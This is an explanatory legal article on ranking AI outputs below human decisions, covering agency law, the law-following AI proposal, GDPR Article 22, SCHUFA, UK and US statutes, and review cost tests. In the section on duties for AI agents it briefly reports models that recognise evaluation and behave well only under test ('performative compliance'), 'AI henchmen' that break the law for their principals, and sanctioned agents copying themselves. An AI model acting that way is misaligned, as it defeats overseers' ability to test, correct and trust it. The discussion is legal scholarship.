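# Making AI Outputs Legally Subordinate to Human Instructions

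## What it means for an AI output to rank below a human instruction

Legal subordination of AI outputs is the use of law, contracts and operating policies to make human decisions prevail over what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces. A rule that does this is called a subordination rule. An AI output is anything the system produces, including a score, a recommendation, a text, or an action in another computer system, such as stopping a payment. Subordination rules are all difficult to write because the AI system cannot itself owe anyone a legal duty.

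Suppose a benefits office uses a system that compares each application with tax records. The system recommends refusing one claimant because her declared income is lower than the income on record. The official handling the claim has read the file and wants to grant it, because the tax figure includes wages from a job that ended in March. Most people would expect the official's decision to prevail, but the reason is less obvious. A statute might give only officials the power to decide, office policy might require staff to use their own judgement, or the case software might let the official type over the recommendation. An office can have any one of these without the others.

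The recommendation in this example is an output. The grant is a decision, an act by which someone with the legal power to do so settles what the claimant will get. When the official enters "pay this claim" into the software, that is an instruction, a direction from a person about what a machine or another person should do. An output can take effect without a decision, for instance if the software posts refusal letters overnight. The law may still treat the refusal as the office's own act through attribution, a legal rule that treats what a machine did as the act of a named person or organisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Attribution determines who is responsible for an output, but it does not rank the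 output below anyone's decision. A refusal that the law attributes to the office may bind the claimant as firmly as one an official wrote.

### Why an AI system is not a subordinate in law

If a junior clerk had recommended refusal, the official's position would be simple, because the clerk has a contract of employment, must follow the office's lawful instructions, and risks dismissal for ignoring them. Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, works in much the same way. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in discussing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as producing text. A human agent must obey the principal, the person they act for, but only where the instructions are lawful. An agent who breaks the law on orders remains personally liable.

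None of this applies to the benefits system, because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued, which people and companies have. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US common law on the subject, requires in section 1.04 that an agent be a person in this sense, and its commentary classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. The Restatement also requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and it is unclear what would count as consent by software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) finds that in criminal law AI counts as software or property and has neither the legal capacity to act nor a guilty mind. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms also starts from the position that AI lacks legal personality.

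What the system does can still be unlawful in substance. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company founder who hands the early work of a business to a team of AI agents. One collects data from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms of service, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to misrepresentation. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because in practice they either comply with it or violate it, whatever their legal classification. A benefits system can likewise refuse a valid claim as effectively as a clerk can, but there is no one to hold to account for the refusal.

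O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a physician's note so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under section 1983, the US statute that allows damages claims against state officials who violate constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the award. If an AI system takes the warden's place, the prisoner has no one to sue, because the system is not a "person" under section 1983, the medical staff were deceived, and the state, O'Keefe and colleagues assume, has immunity under its own law. The example depends heavily on that assumption and on US immunity doctrine generally. Requiring an official to sign each order might give the prisoner someone to sue, though probably only if the official knew enough to be at fault.

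### Three things a subordination rule can do

Because an AI system has no legal duties, a subordination rule has to work in other ways. It can determine the legal effect of the output, place duties on people and organisations, and require technical controls so that the system actually behaves as instructed.

Rules on legal effect come in two versions. In the first, an output has no legal effect until a human adopts it. If a computer recommends refusing a person's claim, the refusal is only a draft, and the claim stays open if the official goes on leave. In the second, the output takes effect at once, but a human may replace it. The person's claim is refused until an official makes a substituted decision, a human decision that by law replaces one a computer has already made. The two versions have different results when nobody acts, and in an understaffed office that difference may matter more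 than anything else in the rule.

An AI output can cause harm even when a rule denies it legal force. Suppose a statute gives force only to an official's determination, but the software still posts a refusal letter each night for every claim with a doubtful score. The letter has no legal force, but the claimant does not know that and goes without the money. The official has broken no rule, because the job never included responsibility for outgoing letters.

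Now suppose the office imposes only a duty. Its policy requires the official to read the file before sending any refusal, and an official who doesn't faces disciplinary action. If no law denies effect to a refusal sent without reading the file, and the software does not block it, the refusal still stands after the official gets a warning.

Technical control usually means an approval gate, which keeps an output from taking effect until an authorised person approves it, or an override function, which lets a person disregard, reverse or replace an output. Suppose a benefits official overrides the software's recommendation and grants a claim, and the software pays it. If the claimant's income is disputed and the benefits statute reserves such cases for a senior officer, the official had no power to grant the claim, and the office may have to recover the money from the claimant. The software carried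 out an instruction that had no legal force. Blycha and colleagues see the same gap in the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves and connect to other systems. These protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

All three can also hold on paper and achieve little. Suppose the statute requires an official's decision, the policy requires a review, and the gate requires a click. An official with eighty files to clear by evening may click "refuse" without opening the file, and formally a human has still decided. Automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, makes this more likely even when the official has time. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) goes as far as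 to say that empirical studies consistently indicate that human oversight "cannot subordinate automation to human agency".

Goldenfein also gives reasons for caution about the evidence behind this strong claim. Much of the research generalises from highly stylised experiments and treats oversight as a single thing, whereas the law uses human overseers in at least three capacities: final decision-makers, system operators and inputs to a supply chain. The benefits official is a final decision-maker, while a technician who watches the system's error rate and can pause it is closer to an operator, so evidence about one job may have little bearing on the other.

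### Whose instruction prevails

The example has so far involved one human, but in practice there are several, and their instructions can each lead to a different result. The provider, which develops or supplies the AI system, may have configured it to treat any income mismatch as grounds for refusal. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the benefits office), may have asked for mismatches to go to a reviewer, a person assigned to approve, reject or change outputs. The official using the system wants to grant the benefit. A regulator may have ordered the office to suspend all decisions that rest on tax matching until it has corrected the records.

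A rule that "human instructions prevail over AI outputs" does not resolve a disagreement between an official and an AI system that recommends a refusal. The recommendation may itself faithfully follow a human instruction, which the provider gave months earlier as a setting. The official is then partly disagreeing with an engineer. Krook describes the developer as a third party to the relationship between a user and an AI agent. Ordinary agency relationships have no such third party, so the AI agent, unlike an ordinary agent, acts under nested instructions from at least two sources.

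Much legal writing on AI agents sets aside the problem of multiple principals. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a single human principal "for simplicity", adding in a footnote that more complicated arrangements are perhaps more likely in reality. At an August 2025 workshop on their article, some participants argued that AI systems serve a network of principals with conflicting claims, which a command-and-control picture of compliance misses (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). Blycha and colleagues note that when one organisation runs several AI agents that act in conflict, somebody also has to settle the chain of command among the agents.

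Existing law partly settles whose instructions prevail. A regulator acting within its statutory powers outranks the office, and the office, as employer, can direct the official except where statute gives the official an independent power to decide. The provider's standing depends mostly on its contract with the office. Providers also build rankings of instructions into their models, but these rankings do not by themselves give anyone legal authority. A workable subordination rule must therefore name the role whose instructions prevail and the scope of that role's authority. The following wording is clumsy but can decide a case: "The decision of the official assigned to the claim prevails over the system's recommendation, subject to any direction under the regulator's statutory powers."

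Even a complete ranking doesn't help when the instruction and the output do not visibly conflict. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online for the physical work. The user never wanted a crime but gave no instruction against it, so there was no instruction that could prevail over what the agent did.

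### Legal duties for the AI agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to close part of this gap by placing legal duties directly on AI agents. They use the term "legal actor" for an entity that the law recognises as capable of actions of its own and subjects to duties. The law need not grant the entity any rights, so a legal actor is not a legal person. The law already protects young children and future generations while asking little or nothing of them, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical bar to imposing duties without granting rights. They respond to the objection that AI is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but they argue that if a knife could perceive that a murder was about to happen and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

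The duties would be as broad as those humans owe, with priority for core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. Developers would have to design agents to refuse to follow unlawful orders or use unlawful means. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law whenever doing so benefits those principals. It presents the case as strongest for agents that exercise government power and leaves open how far to extend the requirement.

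Under this proposal, a human instruction ranks above an AI output only when the instruction is lawful. Agency law limits a human agent's duty to obey in the same way. If the benefits official wanted to grant an ineligible cousin's claim, a law-following system would refuse to process it, and under the proposal it should.

One objection is that a duty without a sanction binds nobody. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin held that to have a duty is to be liable to a sanction for disobedience, and it is hard to see how a court could sanction a benefits system. Fines and prison work on people because people fear them and want things. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) similarly asks why an AI agent would comply if it gets nothing for doing so. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), sanctions did not deter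 the AI agent that received most of them.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the objection depends on threats being the only way to produce compliance. AI agents are artefacts, and the law can require their makers to build them to comply, much as a speed bump slows drivers without the threat of a fine. They draw on a contrast from legal philosophy between the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys only when disobedience would bring too heavy a penalty, and H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view", in which people accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. Whether an AI system could hold that attitude is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues think it is enough that designers can make it act as if it did.

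Sanctions still fall on people. The article sketches duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent, ranging from reasonable care to strict liability. For some government uses, it proposes requiring proof before deployment that the agent follows the law. It also suggests nullification, which would let a person escape a bad contract that a lawless agent drew them into, and let a court set aside a regulatory directive that such an agent issued.

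If design produces the compliance and humans are liable for the failures, what does the agent's own duty add? The article's best answer, given in a footnote, is that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee committed one, so applying that doctrine to AI requires a way to call the agent's behaviour wrongful. On this reading, the duty provides a standard for judging the people behind the agent, which is useful but much less than binding the agent itself as a contract binds a clerk.

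Other writers would rather sanction the AI itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties can work without fear or desire in any rich sense, because AI agents are goal-oriented and tend to act in ways that bring about particular outcomes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and supports registering certain AIs as legal persons, so that there is always a defendant with property to lose. It also identifies a serious weakness in this idea, which is that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials.

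Hernandez Delgado considers the legal half of the law-following proposal workable, since the law already imposes duties on entities without legal personality. Spanish investment funds and communities of property owners have their own tax numbers and separate assets, and can be sued in their own name. UK authorised unit trusts, a form of investment fund, are similar. The comparison only helps up to a point, because a fine on a fund works by taking money from investors and making a manager explain the loss, while a fine on an AI agent would have no effect unless someone had set aside assets for it.

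Some workshop participants worried that the "legal actor" label would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that duties without any rights would be unworkable, since a fair finding that an AI agent broke the law might require a right to counsel, a right of appeal and defences. O'Keefe and colleagues concede the point about rights but maintain that AI agents could have far fewer than most legal persons.

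Hernandez Delgado's main doubt is technical, and it seems to us the more damaging one, because the reply to the sanctions objection depends entirely on design. In experiments, capable models have recognised when they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. An agent might therefore follow the law in testing and break it once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The critique's remedies include monitoring the agent after deployment and restricting what it can do, and both depend on people who can notice and intervene.

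## Which decisions the law already requires a human to make

Anyone writing a subordination rule should first find out which decisions the law already reserves for people, because neither a contract nor an office policy can override a statute. Some laws limit solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Almost any competent employee can provide that involvement, and most of these laws have exceptions. Other laws reserve a decision for a particular kind of person, such as a doctor, a judge or a human manager, and the consent of the person affected usually makes no difference.

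Some laws impose design duties instead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, but it mostly does not specify who makes the decision in a given case.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory text at its start, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right would also cover a decision by software to refuse a welfare claim with no official involved.

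The Court of Justice of the EU, the highest court on EU law, reads the article as a prohibition in principle, although the article uses the word "right". An office can therefore breach it even if no claimant objects.

An organisation may still take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so the office would normally need a law authorising the decision.

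In Germany, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows a benefits authority to issue a fully automated decision only where nothing calls for an official to handle the individual case. If the claimant has stated relevant facts that the automated process would miss, the authority must also take them into account. A claimant who writes on the form that her job ended in March has probably given the authority a reason to involve an official.

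Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, a human may become involved only after the decision has been made, and can then only replace it. Article 22(3) obliges the organisation at least to let the person affected obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where the organisation relies on a statute, that statute sets the safeguards, so a rule-writer has to read it as well as the GDPR. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data such as health records, which an organisation may use for these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law.

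### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions. Until December 2023, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies commonly thought they could avoid it by having an employee sign at the end. The judgment that changed this view is usually called SCHUFA, after the private German company whose credit scores were at issue.

A woman whom the court papers call OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the contractual decisions. The data protection commissioner for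 the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice identified three conditions, all required: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

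The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly, partly because under the recitals a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it could cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The automation condition was easily met, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

The condition about effects mattered most, and to assess it the court looked at what the lender did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The ruling said that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court therefore concluded that the score played a determining role, and that calculating it was already a decision that significantly affected OQ. Article 22 applied to the score even though a bank employee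 made the final decision on the loan.

The court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get the explanation she was entitled to. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank would have to but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's existing credit-scoring statute was enough for an exception to apply, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

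The judgment leaves rule-writers with some awkward questions. "Almost all cases" was a finding of fact about lending practice, and the Court of Justice set no threshold, so it is unclear what would happen if a lender refused, say, two-thirds of applicants with low scores. A score's legal status also seems to depend on how customers use it, which the scoring company may know little about. A high rate of agreement between scores and reviewers' decisions is ambiguous evidence, since an accurate score and an inattentive reviewer would both produce it.

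Noguera expects the reasoning to extend to health, insurance, housing and employment. We think it applies less well to the benefits office, which both runs the system and makes the decision, so there is no gap in responsibility between two organisations. A court would more likely ask directly whether the official had really been involved.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked that question about Uber on 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal for alleged fraud flagged by its software. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because employees on a risk team in Krakow had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

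The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human intervention was much more than a symbolic act. The drivers had never spoken in person with the staff involved, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge those staff had. The deactivations therefore fell under Article 22, and Uber owed the drivers an explanation of the logic behind them. Uber did have human reviewers, but the outcome depended on whether it could prove what they had done. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs to keep records of it from the start, because it may have to explain an individual decision years later.

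### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have changed Article 22 from a right into a conditional permission, allowing organisations to make solely automated decisions where one of the exceptions applies. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

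The reversal would have kept the three exceptions, and the larger change was to the one for contracts. Under the proposal, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Today, a bank that employs loan officers would find it hard to argue that automation is strictly necessary to lend money, and the proposal would have removed that difficulty.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. An early compromise draft appeared to drop it, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the compromise circulated on 21 May, also kept the wording of a right not to be subject to such decisions, but one of its recitals retained the contract point. Under that recital, the fact that a human could make a decision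 does not stop an organisation from automating it. If several automated systems would work equally well, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one, but a human alternative would not count in that comparison.

The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026, and the wording may differ from the May draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party. The original Article 22 and the SCHUFA reading of it remain in force for now.

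### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened this part of it considerably. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now make most solely automated decisions if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*).

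Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Except for the information, these safeguards depend on the person taking action. If software refuses a claim and the claimant does not respond because they are ill or do not understand the letter, no official has to look at the file.

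Two restrictions remain. First, an organisation cannot base a significant solely automated decision on special category data, which includes health data, unless the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. The contract and legal grounds also require a substantial public interest condition to be met. A disability benefit almost always involves health data, so an office that automates refusals of that benefit needs much firmer legal ground than one that only compares incomes. Second, organisations cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public interest purposes, as their lawful basis for these decisions.

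Everything depends on whether a decision is solely automated, which under Article 22A means that there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March 2026, gives the fullest account so far of what this requires. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
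- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

This applies to every decision, so if an office checks one refusal in ten, the other nine are solely automated. The review must also come before the office applies the decision to the claimant. Typing in the data does not count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before anyone knows about the individual case. The ICO contrasts a bank whose system sets credit limits in real time with an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late. The employer's case involves a human decision, because a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

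The official with eighty files to clear by evening would fail this test on any file left unopened. Refusing an application that way would be unlawful in the EU unless an exception covered it, while in the UK it would usually only trigger the safeguards. A UK office might reasonably conclude that it is cheaper to call its refusals automated and handle the complaints than to train and pay people to review each one. Articles 22A to 22D do not seem to prevent this.

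Under the ICO draft, a system takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If it merely applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, the person has decided. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept. This is sensible for payment cards, but "refuse every claim where declared income is below recorded income" is also a simple rule set in advance. On one reading, a benefits office could use that rule to refuse thousands of claims without taking any automated decisions in the legal sense, and claimants would lose the safeguards where the rule is crudest. The better reading is probably that comparing two income records is an analysis of personal information. The draft elsewhere treats automatic assessment of benefit entitlement as a clear case of a solely automated decision, though its example involves profiling. A careful office would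 apply the safeguards under either reading.

The guidance is not settled. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the ICO's landing page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still presented the text as a draft in June. The ICO plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Article 22D also allows ministers to change the test itself by specifying in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A contract that copies the ICO's criteria should therefore set them out in full, so that the parties' duties do not change when the guidance does.

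### California's notice and opt-out

California's regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply to larger businesses and to firms that trade heavily in personal data, so they do not cover a public benefits office. A business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must comply by 1 January 2027. A significant decision provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

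The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the human must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to the ICO's test, and if the business meets them, the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

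Earlier drafts of the Californian rules would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator removed this during 2025. The final rules would probably not cover a lender whose clerks read the score, look at the rest of the application and then refuse nearly every low scorer, because coverage depends on what the reviewer did. In Germany, the same facts would bring the score within Article 22, because under SCHUFA it also matters how far the output determined the result.

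Where the rules apply, the business must give notice before using the technology, let consumers opt out, and explain on request how it reached a decision. One exception is that the business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A lender can therefore lawfully use software alone to refuse an applicant, and have a person review the case only if the applicant appeals.

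### Decisions reserved to a doctor, a manager or a judge

None of the laws discussed so far requires a human decision in every case. But for reserved decisions, the statute names who must decide, and the organisation cannot use a notice, a consent form or an appeal instead.

The clearest examples are in US health insurance. Before paying for a treatment, insurers determine whether it is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review. Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has applied since 1 January 2025, an AI tool used in this process "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical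 history and individual circumstances.

The prohibition applies only to refusals, so software may still approve a treatment without a doctor. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusal. An insurer may also show the doctor an AI recommendation to deny, and the act sets no minimum time for the review. The act covers health plans and health insurers that California regulates, but federal law largely shields employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules, and many Americans get their coverage through such plans.

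Other states have passed similar laws, but their wording differs in ways that matter for drafting rules. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer could argue that a reviewer's brief confirmation supplies a second basis. Texas's SB 815 bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", which is much harder to get around, though there could still be disputes about where administrative support ends and the determination begins. Maryland's HB 820 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying services. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, focuses on the doctor, requiring a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

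The Arizona wording seems to us the most useful of these for a drafter, because it covers how the decision is made as well as who makes it. A statute that specifies only who decides still allows a doctor to approve a screen full of denials at once. However, without records of what the doctor opened and for how long, it would be difficult to prove that the doctor failed to exercise independent judgement.

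The EU Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms, companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision. The human need not belong to a particular profession. The rule covers self-employed people who work through a platform as well as employees, and neither a worker's consent nor contractual necessity exempts a platform from it.

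The directive also requires the platform to give written reasons for restricting, suspending or terminating an account, and to reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for using it. The rule requiring a human to make the decision does not define what making it involves. If a platform assigns the job to a team like Uber's in Krakow, a court will probably face much the same question as the Amsterdam judges did.

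Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds states, and on its own it normally creates no duties between a platform and a driver, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline may have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR in the meantime. A company operating in several EU countries needs to check each national statute, because some may be stricter than the directive.

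Italy has an unusually direct rule for judges. When courts use AI in judicial work, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, always reserves to the judge every decision about how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt. The rule therefore covers intermediate steps, such as deciding which witness is credible, as well as the final judgment. At least on paper, this deals with the problem in SCHUFA, where the score had largely settled the matter before the bank's employee looked at it. It is less clear how the rule treats a judge who adopts an AI summary of the evidence without reading the evidence. Formally, the judge has assessed the facts, and an appeal court may have no way of knowing otherwise.

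### Finding the law that applies

More than one of these laws can apply to the same decision. When a platform in the EU deactivates a driver's account after a fraud alert, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide, and Article 22 of the GDPR also applies if that human's involvement is not meaningful. A health insurer in California must comply with SB 1120 regardless of what the state's privacy regulations permit. A rule-writer should therefore list the outputs that can affect a person, including scores supplied by other companies, and first check whether a statute reserves any of the resulting decisions for a human. If one does, exceptions for consent or contract do not remove that requirement.

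Whether the benefits office needs a human to decide depends on where it is and what data it uses. In Germany, it may automate decisions only where the Social Code allows it, and it must send unusual cases to an official. In the UK, it may automatically refuse a claim using only income data if it provides the safeguards, but it needs specific legal grounds to do so using health data. Where no law requires a human decision, the office can choose whether an official's decision or the software's output takes precedence.

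| Law | Decision covered | What the human must do | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender "draws strongly" | Be meaningfully involved before the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene on request | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene on request; stricter conditions for special category data | 5 February 2026 |
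| California automated decision-making regulations | Decisions by covered businesses on finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare, without human involvement | Decide for people who opt out, or hear appeals where the business relies on the appeal exception | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or competent health professional makes the determination from the individual's circumstances | 1 January 2025 |
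| Texas SB 815 | Adverse determinations in utilisation review | Make the determination, with no automated system making any part of it | 1 September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Denial, delay or modification of health services | Take the decision; an AI tool may not | 1 October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Denial, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | Supply a basis for the decision other than the algorithm | 1 January 2026 |
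| Arizona HB 2175 | Denials based on medical necessity | A medical director reviews each one and exercises independent judgement | 1 July 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract, or equivalent detriment | Take the decision; review it on request | National law due by 2 December 2026 |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025, Article 15 | Judicial decisions on law, facts, evidence and measures | The judge decides each of these | 10 October 2025 |

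## Choosing how the human and the output should rank

An organisation that is free to choose can rank an AI output against a human decision in four ways. These differ most when the human does nothing, so whoever writes the rule should decide early what should happen in that case.

### Four arrangements and the effect of silence

Under prior approval, an output has no effect until a person adopts it. Arizona's rule on medical-necessity denials works this way. If the medical director does nothing, the patient has no denial, but may not have an approval either. In a benefits office, if no official acts, a current recipient keeps getting payments that the software recommended stopping, but a new applicant gets no money.

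Under a veto, the output takes effect unless a person stops it in time. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 airliners to fly the climb or descent that the collision-avoidance system calls for without any action by the pilot. A pilot who disagrees can disconnect the autopilot.

Under later replacement, the output takes effect at once and a person may change the result afterwards. When a UK lender's software refuses an online loan application, the refusal stands unless the applicant asks for human intervention and a person reverses it. Several Australian statutes similarly let an official substitute a new decision for the output. If nobody complains or checks, the output stays in force indefinitely.

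Under machine priority, the output overrides a conflicting human instruction. Pilots, for example, must follow their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller tells them to do something else.

The distinction between approval and veto has been important in the debate on autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes a program that selects a target for a human to approve from one that gives the human a limited time to veto the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on such weapons and whose guidelines these are, considers both unacceptable. The paper argues that a short veto period leaves the human no room for doubt and that approval is subject to automation bias. It cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight,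 in which operators who could approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

A rule should also specify what the human can do besides reject the output. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the human as something a program consults during a calculation, and examines how far the human's answer can change the result. If a route planner offers one route and the driver can only accept or reject it, the paper calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring", because the machine alone determines the route. A driver who chooses among several routes has more influence, and one who answers questions throughout the planning has more still. On this view, an official who can only approve or block a refusal has little control, even though no refusal takes effect without approval. The official may need the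 power to grant part of a claim or ask for a payslip. But more involvement makes the process less predictable and therefore harder to explain afterwards.

### A cost test for prior approval

Prior approval is worth its cost when:

(a − h) × L > c + d

Here a is the error rate without review, h is the error rate with review, and L is the average loss from an error. The cost of reviewing a case is c, and the cost of the resulting delay is d. The left side is the loss that review prevents per case, and the right side is the cost of review to the office and the claimant.

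Suppose the benefits system is wrong in 5% of cases and review reduces that to 1.5%. Each error costs £2,000, and each review costs £5 in staff time and £10 in delay. Review then prevents £70 of loss per case on average, at a cost of £15.

Now suppose that claimants fall behind on their rent while they wait, and the delay costs £80 per case. Review then costs £85 in total but still prevents only £70 of loss, so the office should let the outputs take effect and correct mistakes later. With these figures, that is the better choice whenever delay costs more than £65 per case.

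In this test, L and d should include the claimant's losses. A wrongful refusal saves the office money, so an office that considers only its own budget could conclude that reviewing refusals is never worth the expense.

Each file an official reviews also keeps others waiting, so the delay per case varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this congestion and finds that as waiting becomes more harmful, fewer drafts are worth reviewing, and those that are deserve less effort. A rule that requires review of every output may be worthwhile when an office introduces it but not once a backlog builds up.

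An office can review some cases and not others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for software that reads financial documents, but applies it to each field, using the probability that the software read that field correctly. With the first set of benefits figures, and counting delay as part of the cost, review would be worthwhile wherever that probability was below 97.75%. This method works only if the software's probability estimates are reliable, and it assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

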